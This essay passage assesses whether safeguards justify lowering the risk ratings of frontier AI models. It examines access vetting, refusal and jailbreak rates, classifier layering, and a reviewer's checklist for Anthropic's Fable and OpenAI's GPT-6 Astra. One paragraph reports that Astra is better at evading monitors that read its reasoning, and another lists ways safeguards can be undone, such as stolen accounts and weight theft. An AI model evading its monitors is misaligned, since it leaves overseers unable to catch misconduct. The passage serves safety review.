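Access limits can be just as specific. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to let selected biology researchers use the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. One set of weights can therefore have a different profile for each group of users, although all the groups depend on the same security around the weights.

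Vetting users doesn't make the model less capable. A verified security team gets nearly everything that Mythos can do, and so does a criminal who takes over the team's account. Vetting lowers the probability that the user means harm, but FIPS 199 deliberately leaves that probability out of an impact rating. Access limits can therefore justify releasing a Critical model to a particular group, but the developer should still rate it Critical.

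No published experiment seems to measure how often a malicious applicant passes this kind of vetting, or how often someone steals a verified account. A developer could hire testers to submit false applications and report how many succeeded. The June suspension showed how much depends on identity checks. The government had restricted access only for foreign nationals, but American users lost access too because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time.

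Monitoring makes vetting more useful because the developer can withdraw access from someone who abuses it. Anthropic keeps records of Fable and Mythos use for 30 days by default, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

A reviewer also needs to know how dangerous the shared model was to begin with. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but wanted Anthropic to say what result would have crossed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Unless the company says in advance which of these numbers matters and how high it can go, outsiders can't tell how much danger the biology safeguards are supposed to remove.

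### GPT-6 Astra's layers

OpenAI combined several of these methods when it released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating for cyberattack. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers, and it looks for patterns of misuse after the fact. Accounts that seem risky get a version that refuses more kinds of requests. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue.

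The main published figure is Astra's refusal rate of 91.5 per cent in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would not be enough to separate the capability. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made twenty attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 0.83

Real attempts are not independent. Someone using a poor method may fail every time, and OpenAI may notice the account before the twentieth try, but a skilled attacker learns from each failure.

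The case for a lower rating therefore depends on the other layers, and on whether they fail independently. Suppose a classifier misses 5 per cent of harmful requests. If its mistakes are independent of the model's, about 0.4 per cent of requests will get past both. But if the same disguise gets requests past both, the figure could be as high as 5 per cent, about twelve times higher. IEC asks engineers to rule out this kind of dependent failure. A reviewer would most want to know how often attacks succeed against all the layers together, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give that rate.

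OpenAI also published ExploitBench results for Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not for the public version. These results are good evidence for the Critical rating. A lower rating for the public version would require the same tests on that version, with its safeguards on and attackers trying to defeat them.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that do not appear to involve cybersecurity.

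The limits on users would not stop Astra from misusing its abilities on its own. To address that risk, OpenAI relies on training and on a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Some of that drop could come from misconduct the monitor missed, because Astra is better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. However, Astra also behaved better than Sol in the tests with decoy targets.

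OpenAI kept Astra's rating at Critical despite these safeguards. That seems right given the published evidence, which supports the claim that misuse has become much harder but does not establish that the public version warrants only a High rating.

### A reviewer's checklist

Someone reviewing a request for a lower rating could ask four questions.

1. **What has the developer separated?** The request should name the capability, its level before the separation, and the route to harm: misuse, theft or the model's own actions. A lower rating for one route leaves the others unchanged. The developer should also list what its safeguards are not meant to stop, as Anthropic has done for Fable 5's cyber classifiers.

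2. **How did the developer test the separation?** If it changed the training, experts should retrain the model and compare it with one that never had the knowledge. If it put safeguards around the model, skilled attackers should test the whole deployment, with its tools and its fallback model. In both cases the developer should report how much useful ability it lost.

3. **What would undo it?** The answer depends on the method:

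| Method | What could undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Extensive retraining on the missing material, or tools that supply it |
| Unlearning | A modest amount of retraining |
| Refusals and classifiers | Theft or release of the weights, or a jailbreak that gives more help than the fallback model |
| Access limits | Theft or release of the weights, stolen accounts, or weak identity checks |

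4. **When will the developer rate the deployment again?** It should do so after any event in the table, and whenever it changes the model, the safeguards, the tools or the permitted users. This includes changes that help legitimate users. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring virology and toxicology, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. In September, Anthropic widened the cyber safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the new model was better at hacking. NIST's three-year limit for revisiting a system's category would be far too long here, because Anthropic changed Fable's model or safeguards at least four times in the five months after its launch.
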